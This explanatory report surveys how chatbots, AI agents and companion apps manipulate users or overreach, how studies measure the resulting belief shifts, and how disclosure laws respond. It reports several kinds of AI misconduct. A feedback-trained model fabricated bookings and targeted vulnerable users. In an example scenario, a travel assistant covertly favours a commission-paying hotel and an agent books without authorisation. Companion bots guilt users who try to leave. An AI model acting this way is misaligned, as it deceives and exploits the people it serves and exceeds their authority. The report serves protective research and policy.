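# User tools and policy for resisting manipulation and overreach by AI systems

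## What resisting an AI system means

Chatbots and other conversational AI systems answer questions, give advice and keep people company. AI agents, a newer kind of system, also act for their users, such as by buying, booking or editing files. People consult these systems on decisions about money, health, work and relationships, and the answers influence what they think and do. Most of that influence is ordinary and welcome, but a system can also steer its user toward someone else's goals without the user noticing, encourage a dependence that mainly serves the provider, or do things nobody asked it to do. Researchers, companies and legislators have responded with warnings, monitoring software, user settings, limits on agents, bans and rights to sue. Comparing these protections requires some idea of what they protect against and what a well-protected person could do.

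### Manipulation and its neighbours

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, whether by honest argument or by trickery. Manipulation is persuasion that works by hiding itself or by exploiting a weakness in judgment, rather than by giving reasons the person can weigh. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*: rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny, which manipulation bypasses.

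*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the most influential account of the difference. It argues that you can influence a decision by changing a person's options or by changing how the person understands them. In its example, the manager of a car dealership wants her sales staff to work late in summer. She could point out that shoppers stay out later on long evenings, so late shifts earn more commission, or she could offer overtime pay. Both are honest persuasion, because the staff know what she wants and can say no. If she threatens to fire anyone who leaves early, she is coercing them. Coercion leaves them only one acceptable option, but they still understand their position. If she has no power to fire anyone, she is deceiving them instead, because the threat makes them decide based on a false belief about their options.

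Manipulation can involve deception, but a manipulator can also use true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by bringing up recent, real plane crashes.

Susser and colleagues argue that influence must be hidden to be manipulative. Either the target is unaware of it, or the manipulator has undermined the everyday assumptions that would have let the target become aware. Manipulation usually exploits vulnerabilities too, and the worst kinds target those of a particular person, but neither is necessary. On this view, friends who openly tempt someone trying not to drink by parading fine martinis are not manipulating that person. They are if they secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol, even if the person stays sober and is glad of it.

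Not every philosopher accepts that manipulation must be hidden. Anne Barnhill counts a blatant guilt trip as manipulation. Susser and colleagues reply that if the target cannot resist, the guilt trip is coercion, and if the target can resist but doesn't, bad reasons moved them. That reply probably oversimplifies the case of chatbots. A companion chatbot, which simulates a continuing personal relationship, can answer a goodbye with open reproach, and a lonely user may see what it is doing and stay anyway. On the strict hidden-influence view, manipulation would end as soon as the user understood it. Yet Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, cite an experiment in which people who correctly saw that an assistant was steering their shopping still often chose the promoted product. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation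 but warns that relying on it can backfire. The definition above therefore covers influence that is hidden or that exploits a weakness.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues think the influence isn't hidden even without that explanation, because people rely on reliable assumptions and anyone can guess roughly why the warnings are there. But if people learned that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to print the warnings, they would rightly feel manipulated. Chatbot users also rely on assumptions, for instance that an assistant describes one hotel more favorably than another because of something about the hotels.

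### Four tests for a machine

Susser and colleagues hold that influence is manipulation only if someone intends it to be hidden. This condition is hard to apply to software, since the developers may not have intended to hide anything. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe AI manipulation along four axes, which can serve as tests: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* to change people if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can check for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram of the system's actions, the world and the reward, then looking for a path from action to reward that runs through the user's beliefs or moods. The system may never act on the incentive. A model can also pick up manipulative habits without one, by imitating the novels and internet text it was trained on.

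A system has *intent* in this sense if it acts on the incentive reliably and not by accident. Using the term does not imply that the system has a mind. Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One promising test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts in a way that preserves its influence over the user. However, there is no agreed method, and several proposed ones need access to the model's internal representation of the world, which is hard to get from a language model.

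*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The obvious way to measure it is to ask people, but the question can prompt them to say yes, and they may be wrong about how the system works, as may its designers.

That leaves *harm*, or whether the person would have been better off had the system not acted. The comparison is difficult because people change anyway, often for the better, and a news app that updates someone's beliefs does not injure them just by doing so. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the subversion of someone's judgment, and it occurs in every manipulation. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, are concerned mainly with outcomes.

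Nobody has combined the four tests into one agreed definition. Covertness and harm describe what happens to the user, so user tools mostly address those. Incentive and intent are more for developers and regulators to address, since they can change how a system is trained.

### How manipulation arises without a manipulator

Many chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training shifts the chatbot toward answers with a high predicted reward. If these people slightly prefer agreement to correction, the result can be sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

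*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of this. Let $A$ be 1 when an answer endorses the user's stated belief and 0 when it doesn't, let $r$ be the learned reward, and let $p$ be the share of endorsing answers before this stage of training. To a first approximation, the direction in which that share moves depends on the covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A, r) = p(1-p)\,\big(E[r \mid A=1] - E[r \mid A=0]\big).$$

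The factor $p(1-p)$ is positive whenever the model sometimes agrees and sometimes doesn't, so the direction of change depends on the bracket, which compares the average scores of agreeing and other answers. If agreeing answers score higher, training produces more agreement, even if no developer wants a flatterer. In the paper's computational experiments, such reward gaps were common and caused drift in every configuration.

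Rewarding engagement can have a similar effect. Carroll and colleagues describe a video recommender whose best strategy might be to draw users into a long series, because people dislike quitting something they have already put hours into.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small safety-trained model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book travel with a tool that failed out of the user's sight. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors, and after training the model reported bookings that didn't exist or questioned whether the trip was a good idea. In a therapy-like setting, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in vulnerable users and behave properly with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable.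 Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often found little wrong. The study shows that training on user feedback can produce manipulation, but not how common this is in real products, because other language models played the users and the researchers deliberately made the feedback exploitable.

Basol, in *Designing AI for humans*, calls this emergent manipulation. She distinguishes it from structural manipulation, which comes from design choices such as engagement-driven ranking, and from manipulation by outsiders who use AI as a tool. A user may be unable to tell the three apart.

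### Overreach

An AI system overreaches when it goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised, or beyond the role it should have.

- A man asks an AI agent to find the cheapest replacement for his coffee grinder. The agent finds one and buys it with his saved card.
- A woman mentions her divorce while getting help with a letter to her landlord. Three months later she asks the same assistant for holiday ideas, and it suggests resorts "for a fresh start after the separation".
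- A teenager tells a companion chatbot about panic attacks. The chatbot presents itself as a licensed therapist and starts a course of treatment.

None of this has to involve manipulation. The grinder may be a good one, and the man has the receipt in his inbox, but he had authorised only a search. Still, the two problems can reinforce each other. A system could use remembered facts about a divorce to target a person's weak spots, and a false claim to a licence is both deception and overreach. The therapist's role also carries duties. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, note that mental healthcare professionals are supposed to help patients recover their autonomy, and that mental health chatbots do not replicate this relationship.

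### Resistance as a chain of steps

Resistance is a person's ability to notice improper influence, keep their own judgment, act on it, leave, and seek redress. Dividing this ability into six steps is useful because different protections support different steps.

| Step | What the person does | Protections that serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees that the system is steering, or has exceeded its role | Labels; inoculation, which shows people a weakened form of a tactic beforehand; just-in-time warnings, which appear alongside the manipulative message |
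| Judge | Works out which parts of the advice stand up | Explanations and independent sources; cognitive forcing, a design that makes users pause or write a response before they continue |
| Hold or revise the belief | Keeps or changes their view for reasons they have weighed | The same tools, plus limits on flattery and on what the system remembers |
| Act | Chooses according to that view | Spending caps and confirmation steps for agents; a duty of loyalty, which requires a system to put its user's interests before its provider's |
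| Leave | Ends the conversation or drops the service | Time limits, easy exits and deletion; bans on dark patterns, meaning design features that steer users against their own interests |
| Seek redress | Gets the damage undone or compensated | Records, complaints and regulators; a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue without waiting for a regulator |

The first step is harder with AI than with most tools. Buijsman and colleagues point out that a broken shovel looks broken, and that radiologists learn the known ways in which an MRI scan goes wrong. AI systems mostly give no such signals, so users have to go by a general impression of how reliable the system is, and end up relying on it too much or too little.

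Awareness alone is not enough either. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluations should treat recognition, recalibrated trust, limits on belief or behaviour change, active resistance and leaving as separate outcomes. In their experiment, disclosures of manipulative tactics lowered people's opinion of a manipulative chatbot's ethics more than their intention to follow its advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that dismissable warnings made people less likely to take steered recommendations but did not measurably increase the number of manipulative messages they flagged. The steps are therefore an ideal order, and people skip some of them, as when a spending cap on an agent works for a user who has noticed nothing.

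### Measuring protection

Four measures cover most of the experiments on this subject.

*Recognition* is whether a person notices the manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, for example, measured the share of scripted manipulative messages that a participant flagged. *Compliance* is how often people choose what the system steered them toward. *Belief shift* is how far a person's rated belief moves toward what the system was promoting. Participants typically rate a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and the researcher subtracts the first rating from the second. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) used a continuous slider because it picks up small changes that a coarser scale would miss.

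Counting manipulative tactics in transcripts does not work well as a cheaper substitute for studying participants. Shen and colleagues tried four existing automated frameworks for rating manipulation and persuasion, and the ratings did not track how much people's beliefs changed. In studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether the manipulation succeeded.

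With belief shift in hand, the protection that a tool gives is

$$\text{protection} = 1 - \frac{\text{belief shift with the tool}}{\text{belief shift without the tool}}.$$

Zero means the tool did nothing, one means it stopped the whole average shift, and a negative value means it backfired. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, people without the disclosures moved an average of 15.30 points toward the chatbot's hidden aim, and people with them moved 3.30. One minus 3.30/15.30 is about 0.78, or 78% protection. The ratio becomes erratic when the shift without the tool is small, so reports should also give the absolute difference (here 12 points). It is also a ratio of averages, and individuals in both groups varied by far more than 12 points. It works poorly for measuring compliance, because some people would have picked the promoted option anyway, and a tool shouldn't be expected to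 stop them.

A worse problem is that someone who refuses to believe anything an AI system says has a belief shift of zero, and so a perfect score. *Discernment* corrects for this by taking the rate at which a person accepts sound advice and subtracting the rate at which they accept steered advice. If an assistant makes seven sound suggestions and three steered ones, a user who accepts all ten has a discernment of zero, as does a user who rejects all ten and so loses seven pieces of good advice. A user who accepts six of the sound suggestions and one of the steered ones scores 6/7 − 1/3, or about 0.52. That user is resisting, despite accepting one steered suggestion. Smith and colleagues warn against interfaces that encourage indiscriminate distrust, but every participant in their study talked to a chatbot with a harmful aim, so we cannot tell from the 78% how much of the effect came from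 better judgment and how much from general suspicion.

### One trip, step by step

Marta is planning four nights in Lisbon with an AI travel assistant. The company behind it earns a commission from a hotel chain, here called Alder, and the assistant favours Alder without mentioning this. (Marta and Alder are invented. The central trick comes from the hotel task in the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues.)

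She first asks about neighbourhoods. The assistant compliments her taste and recommends an area that has two Alder hotels. She gives a budget of €140 a night and adds that street noise ruined her last holiday. When she asks for places to stay, the assistant writes three glowing sentences about an Alder hotel and one flat sentence about a nearby guesthouse. It leaves out that the Alder room costs €165 and has a guest rating of 4.0, while the guesthouse costs €130 and has a rating of 4.5. When she asks which is quieter, the assistant replies that some guests have complained about noise at the guesthouse. Three out of four hundred did, but about as many complained about the Alder hotel.

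Under the four tests, the commission counts as an incentive for the company, and the system has one too if its training rewarded Alder bookings. An auditor could test for intent by moving the commission to another chain and checking whether the system then uses the warm adjectives for that chain instead. The influence is covert because Marta doesn't know about this. The harm, if she books, is €140 over the four nights and probably a worse stay.

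*Notice.* No single message looks wrong. A "sponsored" label might have helped on a results page, but *TourMart* (2026) observes that when an AI travel agent compresses ten options into one sentence, there is no place to put one. A just-in-time warning could point out the lopsided descriptions while she is reading them.

To judge for herself, she asks for a table of prices, ratings and noise complaints. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that the best short prompt of this kind cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of forty-seven on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

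*Hold or revise.* Before the conversation, Marta would have rated the statement "an Alder hotel is the best choice for my trip" 30 out of 100. Without the warning and the table, she would have ended at 70, a shift of 40 points. With them she ends at 38, a shift of 8, so the protection is 1 − 8/40, or 80%. (A real person can't have the same conversation twice, so experiments compare groups.) She does drop her plan to stay near the airport, because the travel times support the assistant's case for a central area, and that makes it good advice whatever the motive behind it.

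*Act.* She books the guesthouse. If she had fully understood what the assistant was doing but still taken the Alder room, because she was tired or it was one click away, she would have complied just as much as someone who noticed nothing.

She *leaves* by planning the rest of the trip elsewhere and deleting the conversation, including the remark about noise. An assistant would obstruct this step if it made the itinerary hard to export or kept asking whether she was sure.

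Resistance can also mean *seeking redress*. Marta has nothing to recover so far. But suppose the assistant was an agent with access to her card, and it booked a non-refundable Alder room while she was still comparing. It has then overreached as well as manipulated her, and the warning about lopsided descriptions comes too late. A confirmation step before payment would have prevented the booking. Without one, Marta has to seek a refund or go to a regulator or a court, and she needs evidence. She should have saved the transcript before deleting it. The commission agreement would also be evidence, but it is in the company's files.

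## How much AI systems sway people who have no protection

Marta's 40-point swing toward the Alder hotel is an invented number. Most of the shifts researchers have measured are smaller, and some of the most quoted figures are easy to misread. The size of the shift matters for judging protections, because a warning that halves a 30-point shift helps people far more than one that halves a 3-point shift.

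### What the systems do

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested each of 14 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral on 660 prompts, each targeting one of six dark patterns. Three language models judged whether each answer contained the targeted pattern, and on average 48% of answers did.

| Pattern | What the judges looked for | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
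|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% | 52% | 94% |
| User retention | Fostering a false sense of friendship | 77% | 41% | 97% |
| Harmful generation | Producing dangerous or misleading material | 55% | 15% | 86% |
| Anthropomorphism | Implying that the chatbot is a person or has feelings | 35% | 1% | 76% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | 1% | 64% |
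| Sycophancy | Dishonestly reinforcing the user's views | 13% | 1% | 32% |

The researchers wrote the prompts to draw out each pattern, and they tested models from 2024 or earlier without the private instructions that companies add in their products. The 48% average therefore doesn't measure how often dark patterns appear in ordinary conversations, although Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite the result as a sign that such behaviour is common. One category, harmful generation, mostly concerns what a model will write on request and has little to do with manipulating the person who asked, but the average is still 47% without it.

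Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the patterns in 30% of answers, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B showed them in 61%. Models from the same company tended to score alike. All the models faced the same prompts, so much of this behaviour probably depends on how a company trains its models and could be avoided.

The low figure for sycophancy depends on the test. Stanford (2026) describes research in which models endorsed harmful conduct in 47% of their responses to prompts about it. A model that avoids lying about the climate can still tell someone who has treated a friend badly that they did nothing wrong.

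Reading single answers also misses what happens outside the conversation. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties nonprofit, selects 37 patterns that could apply to chatbots from published taxonomies of dark patterns. It sorts them into five groups: exploiting data and memory, misleading people, prolonging use, faking an emotional connection, and pressing for money. Some are things a chatbot writes, such as a claim to be a therapist, while others are product features, such as default data sharing or obstacles to deleting an account. The report gives examples from existing products but doesn't measure how common any pattern is.

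The AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), a briefing from Trinity College Dublin, examined the companion apps Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi and found 276 dark patterns and 171 cases of anthropomorphic design. Linky, Paradot and Replika give each relationship a score, which rises with use and unlocks features such as more "intimacy". Paradot's characters have jobs and home cities, as in a dating profile. Replika keeps a diary of what the character supposedly did while the user was away. Somebody had to design the scoring systems, whereas a model might pick up flattery from its training data without anyone intending it.

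The total of 276 is hard to compare with other counts because it depends on how many screens the researchers visited and how finely they divided what they saw. The AI Accountability Lab also acknowledges that it is difficult to confirm how far these features succeed in manipulating anyone, which would have to be tested in experiments on people.

### Advice without a hidden aim

A useful baseline is how often people follow advice from a chatbot that isn't trying to mislead them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had asked for personal advice said they had followed it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite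 a later version of the trial with 6,474 participants, in which up to 79% did.

These figures overstate the chatbot's effect. They rely on people's own reports, and someone whom GPT-4o told to walk more may have been planning to anyway. The control group doesn't resolve this, because it also got chatbot advice, about hobbies, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed it. Since no group went without advice, the 16-point difference only compares advice on two kinds of subject.

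More troublingly, people did not become more cautious as the stakes rose. More than 60% followed the advice even when acting on it would be hard to reverse or have serious consequences. This did no obvious damage in the trial, since the researchers screened every message and found only 0.09% potentially harmful, none of which reached a participant. But the trial can't measure how well people tell good advice from bad, because they received almost no bad advice.

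Other evidence suggests that people don't accept everything an AI system tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which an AI system gave moral advice with better or worse justifications, and few people adopted the badly justified advice. But a manipulative system has good reason to avoid the visibly poor arguments that put people off.

### Assistants with a hidden objective

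Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either money or emotional problems, such as a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant and rated them again. The first group's assistant was neutral. The second group's had secret instructions to promote a harmful option, and the third group's had the same instructions plus a set of established psychological tactics.

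In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 28.3% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, so the gap is between 26 and 33 points.) In the emotional decisions, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. The neutral assistant also helped people correct mistakes. They switched to the best financial option in 31.7% of cases with it, against 5.3% with the manipulative one. Manipulation therefore also deprived people of good advice they would otherwise have received.

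The psychological tactics added almost nothing to the assistant's influence. The assistant that had them moved people to harmful financial options in 59.6% of cases, slightly less often than the assistant with only the hidden objective. The tactics may also have made people more suspicious. In the financial decisions, 28.9% of the people who met the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being prompted, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only the hidden objective. Most people in both groups still called their assistant helpful. Manipulation is therefore hard to catch by its style, since an assistant can sway people by choosing which facts to mention.

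In a study of belief shift, Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people in the US and UK talk to GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with personal data. Some versions of the assistant had a harmful hidden aim, some had a beneficial one and some had none. Each version was tested with and without a profile of the user. Beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points out of 100.

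That average ignores direction. Someone who moved 15 points away from the assistant's aim counts as much as someone who moved 15 points toward it, and the average includes people whose assistant had no aim at all. The paper also reports a standardised effect size, Cohen's $d$, which here is the average change with its sign kept, divided by the standard deviation of the changes. From the two published values,

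$$\text{average net change} = d \times \text{SD} \approx 0.148 \times 22.4 \approx 3.3 \text{ points}.$$

The median change was close to zero. So a typical participant hardly moved, while a minority moved a long way, in both directions. (By contrast, the 15.30 points that Smith and colleagues found without disclosures were a net movement toward the chatbot's goal.)

A harmful hidden aim still roughly doubled the odds that a person would move toward the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01), which is a sign of manipulation. If 30% of people would have moved that way anyway, doubling the odds would raise the share to about 46%. A smaller replication with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 participants gave nearly the same overall figures (an average absolute shift of 15.8 points and a $d$ of 0.167), so the result is less likely to be peculiar to one model.

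Sabour and colleagues probably found so much more movement than Shen and colleagues because of what they asked people to decide. Their participants chose among unfamiliar options and relied mainly on the assistant for information about them. Shen and colleagues asked about broad claims on which most adults already have a view, such as whether overworking can improve life outcomes. If this explanation is right, people are most exposed when they consult an assistant about something they know little about, which is often why they consult one.

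In planning tasks run by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people without any protection took the option the assistant steered them toward 71.7% of the time. That group had only 30 members, though, and there is no baseline because nobody planned with an honest assistant. Across the whole study, compliance was highest, at 77%, where the assistant used flattery or agreement, and participants flagged only 4% of those messages. Sycophancy was, however, the rarest pattern in *DarkBench*.

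### Goodbyes

Companion apps usually aim to keep someone talking, so researchers can measure their influence by how long users stay and how many messages they send. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Two coders sorted the replies. Some made the user feel they were leaving too soon, some tempted them with a reason to stay, and some described the character physically holding them back.

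Manipulative replies followed 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, had none, so a companion app can evidently operate without them. Flourish focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

Users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations across three sets of real conversations. The share rose with the length of the conversation and passed half among the most engaged users, so an app gets the most chances to sway its heaviest users as they leave.

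To test the tactics, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. Those who received a friendly goodbye in return stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When Jessie instead replied that she wanted to say one more thing before they left, people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other tactics worked less well than this, but better than the friendly goodbye. Even the needy "I exist solely for you" kept people chatting for 42 seconds.

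Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed longer, but curiosity was part of the reason after the "one more thing" message. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the person was being polite. Some reassured Jessie or offered to come back later.

The extra time per person was small, about 82 seconds in the most effective condition. It's also debatable whether saying there is "one more thing" is manipulative when it's true. But the result held up in a second experiment with 1,160 people, and it was no weaker after a 5-minute conversation than after a 15-minute one, so the effect doesn't require a long relationship with the app.

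These tactics don't necessarily drive users away. In a further study, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye and 74 after physical restraint. After the curiosity message it was 43, about the same as after the neutral goodbye, even though people rated the curiosity message as more manipulative. A company that drops whatever annoys its customers would therefore keep the curiosity message, which is the most effective tactic.

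### Open argument

A large change of mind is not in itself a sign of manipulation. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which a chatbot used tailored evidence to argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Belief fell by about 12 points, several times the net movement in the study by Shen and colleagues. Using a warmer tone or describing the chatbot as a human rather than a machine made no measurable difference, as one would expect if the arguments themselves changed people's minds.

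AI systems can persuade people of falsehoods as well as correct them. Shen and colleagues cite two papers by Thomas Costello and co-authors. The first, from 2024, found that dialogues with AI durably reduced conspiracy beliefs. The second, from 2026, found that language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracies. The two kinds of conversation may feel much the same to someone without independent knowledge of the topic.

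*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) examines what makes chatbots persuasive. The UK's AI Security Institute describes three experiments in which participants held conversations with one of 19 models. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, the research showed that prompting and post-training (further training after a model has learned from a mass of text) can make a model more persuasive and sometimes less accurate. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) puts the persuasive effect of frontier models at 12 to 16 percentage points.

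The loss of accuracy makes it harder to distinguish argument from manipulation. People can judge an argument properly only if its facts are true or can be checked, and few people check a dozen claims in the middle of a chat. A model trained to win arguments could end up deceiving people while appearing to reason with them. However, AISI has so far seen little evidence of malicious persuasion at scale.

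### Who is more easily swayed

The evidence on individual differences is limited. In the advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues, younger people, religious believers and more experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice. Education and gender made no clear difference. Nearly all the advice was sound, so following it was hardly a weakness, but the result for experienced users gives reason to doubt that practice with chatbots makes people warier of them.

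Trust in AI may be a better predictor of who gets swayed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 between trusting AI and taking steered recommendations, meaning trust accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. They measured trust after the task, so going along with the assistant may have raised it. Skill at spotting misinformation was almost unrelated to compliance, though more skilled people flagged slightly more of the manipulative messages. Sabour and colleagues linked lower self-esteem to worse financial choices, but they tested several traits on 233 people, so the link could have arisen by chance.

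Knowing more about the user has made AI systems only modestly more persuasive. Giving GPT-4o personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues suspect that this increase is a lower bound, because a commercial assistant may have access to hundreds of past conversations, while theirs had a questionnaire. Shen and colleagues write that earlier research on political microtargeting found mixed gains over generic messages that were already persuasive.

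The people at greatest risk are mostly missing from these experiments. Sabour and colleagues screened out anyone whose physical or mental health might make the study distressing, and Shen and colleagues avoided high-stakes topics. These sensible precautions probably make the results too reassuring. Averages can also hide large effects on a small group. Williams and colleagues found that a model could learn to mislead only the 2% of simulated users who were vulnerable. If a real system did that and shifted each of those people by 50 points, the average shift across all users would be one point.

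### How long the effects last

Most of these measurements stop within minutes. Sabour and colleagues and Shen and colleagues took their final ratings straight after the conversation, and De Freitas and colleagues let people continue for at most ten minutes. After leaving the chat, a person might return to their original view within hours, or might already have bought the product.

The advice trial followed people for two to three weeks, long enough for them to act on any advice. It found that personal advice had no lasting benefit or harm for wellbeing compared with a chat about hobbies. About 6% to 8% of people in every group developed noticeably worse symptoms of anxiety or depression, whatever they had discussed. Each person had only one conversation, so the trial can't show the effects of daily use.

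Findings on longer use are mixed. Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness and another in which extensive use increased it. Gausen describes longitudinal research at the AI Security Institute in which moderately relationship-seeking systems produced stronger attachment than more extreme ones, and in which people came to seek AI companionship more while enjoying it less. If that last pattern holds for commercial apps, a company's usage figures could rise while its customers enjoyed the product less.

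## Labels, notices and training that warn people in general terms

The simplest way to protect people from this kind of influence is to tell them about it beforehand. A label can identify a chatbot as software or a recommendation as paid for, and a short lesson can teach people the tactics they are likely to face. Everyone gets the same information whatever the system writes, so a company can provide it without monitoring conversations. Legislators also favor this approach. Almost every chatbot bill proposed in the United States would require a notice that the user isn't talking to a human, or a warning about time spent, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank.

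### Why a label might work

People weigh a message differently once they know who is behind it and what that person wants. If a friend praises a hotel and you then learn that it pays her for each booking, you start to wonder about the places she didn't mention. Marketing researchers call this awareness persuasion knowledge. If manipulation is hidden influence, as Susser and colleagues argue, this awareness should do more than make people wary, because exposing the influence turns it into an open attempt at persuasion, which a person can turn down.

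The EU's AI Act relies on similar reasoning. In its guidelines on the Act's transparency rules, the European Commission (2026) explains that people who know they are dealing with an AI system can make informed decisions about its output, avoid relying on it too much and adjust their trust.

All this assumes that people see the label, believe it, and learn something new from it that bears on the quality of the advice. People often learn nothing new from the words "this is an AI system". Marta knew from the start that her travel assistant was software, but she didn't know about Alder's commission, which a "sponsored" label would have revealed. An identity notice matters more where someone could mistake the system for a person, as on a telephone helpline.

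A label could even add to a system's influence. Some readers may take "AI" as a sign of expertise, as *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) points out.

### Chatbots that must identify themselves

Three of the main notice duties are now in force.

| Law | In force since | When the notice is due |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | By the start of the first interaction, unless it is obvious that the person is dealing with an AI system |
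| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | For any user of a companion chatbot, if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. For users the operator knows are minors, in every case, with a reminder at least every three hours of continuing use |
| New York General Business Law, section 1702 | 5 November 2025 | For every user of an AI companion, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours if it continues |

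The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the date for chatbot notices. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the only Article 50 duty delayed was a separate one, to put machine-readable marks in generated content so that software can detect it. Only systems already on the market before 2 August have until 2 December to comply with that duty. Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

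Under the Commission's guidelines, a line in the terms and conditions isn't sufficient notice, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant" or stating that the service "uses LLMs". The exception for obvious cases applies only where there is almost no doubt that the user is dealing with an AI. It can cover a coding tool sold only to professional developers, but not a helpdesk chatbot on a public website. An AI agent that contacts other people has to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for.

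Under the European Commission's guidelines, one prominent notice that a system is AI is usually enough. Periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where the risks are greater, for instance with companion chatbots, with children or elderly users, and in financial or health advice, but the guidelines don't set an interval. Providers must also design systems to disclose that they are AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about it.

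California's rule for adults is looser. The legislature didn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), a law firm's briefing, suggests that companies give the notice even to customers who probably know they're talking to an AI, because users may sue. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have required a notice for all users at the start of any companion conversation and every three hours after that. The enacted law, the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, requires the three-hour reminder, which also suggests taking a break, only for users the operator knows are minors.

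New York kept the reminders for all users but softened the wording. The original bill, in the New York State Senate's records, required a statement that the companion is "unable to feel human emotion". If written, the statement had to be in bold capitals of at least 16-point type. The enacted text, the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), requires only a clear statement that the user is not communicating with a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users can't sue, according to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

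The three-hour interval doesn't account for people who use these apps in short sessions, which is common. Someone in New York who opens a companion app ten times a day for twenty minutes each spends over three hours with it, but the law guarantees them only one notice a day because no single conversation lasts long enough to trigger the reminder. An adult in California who plainly knows that the companion is software may get no notice.

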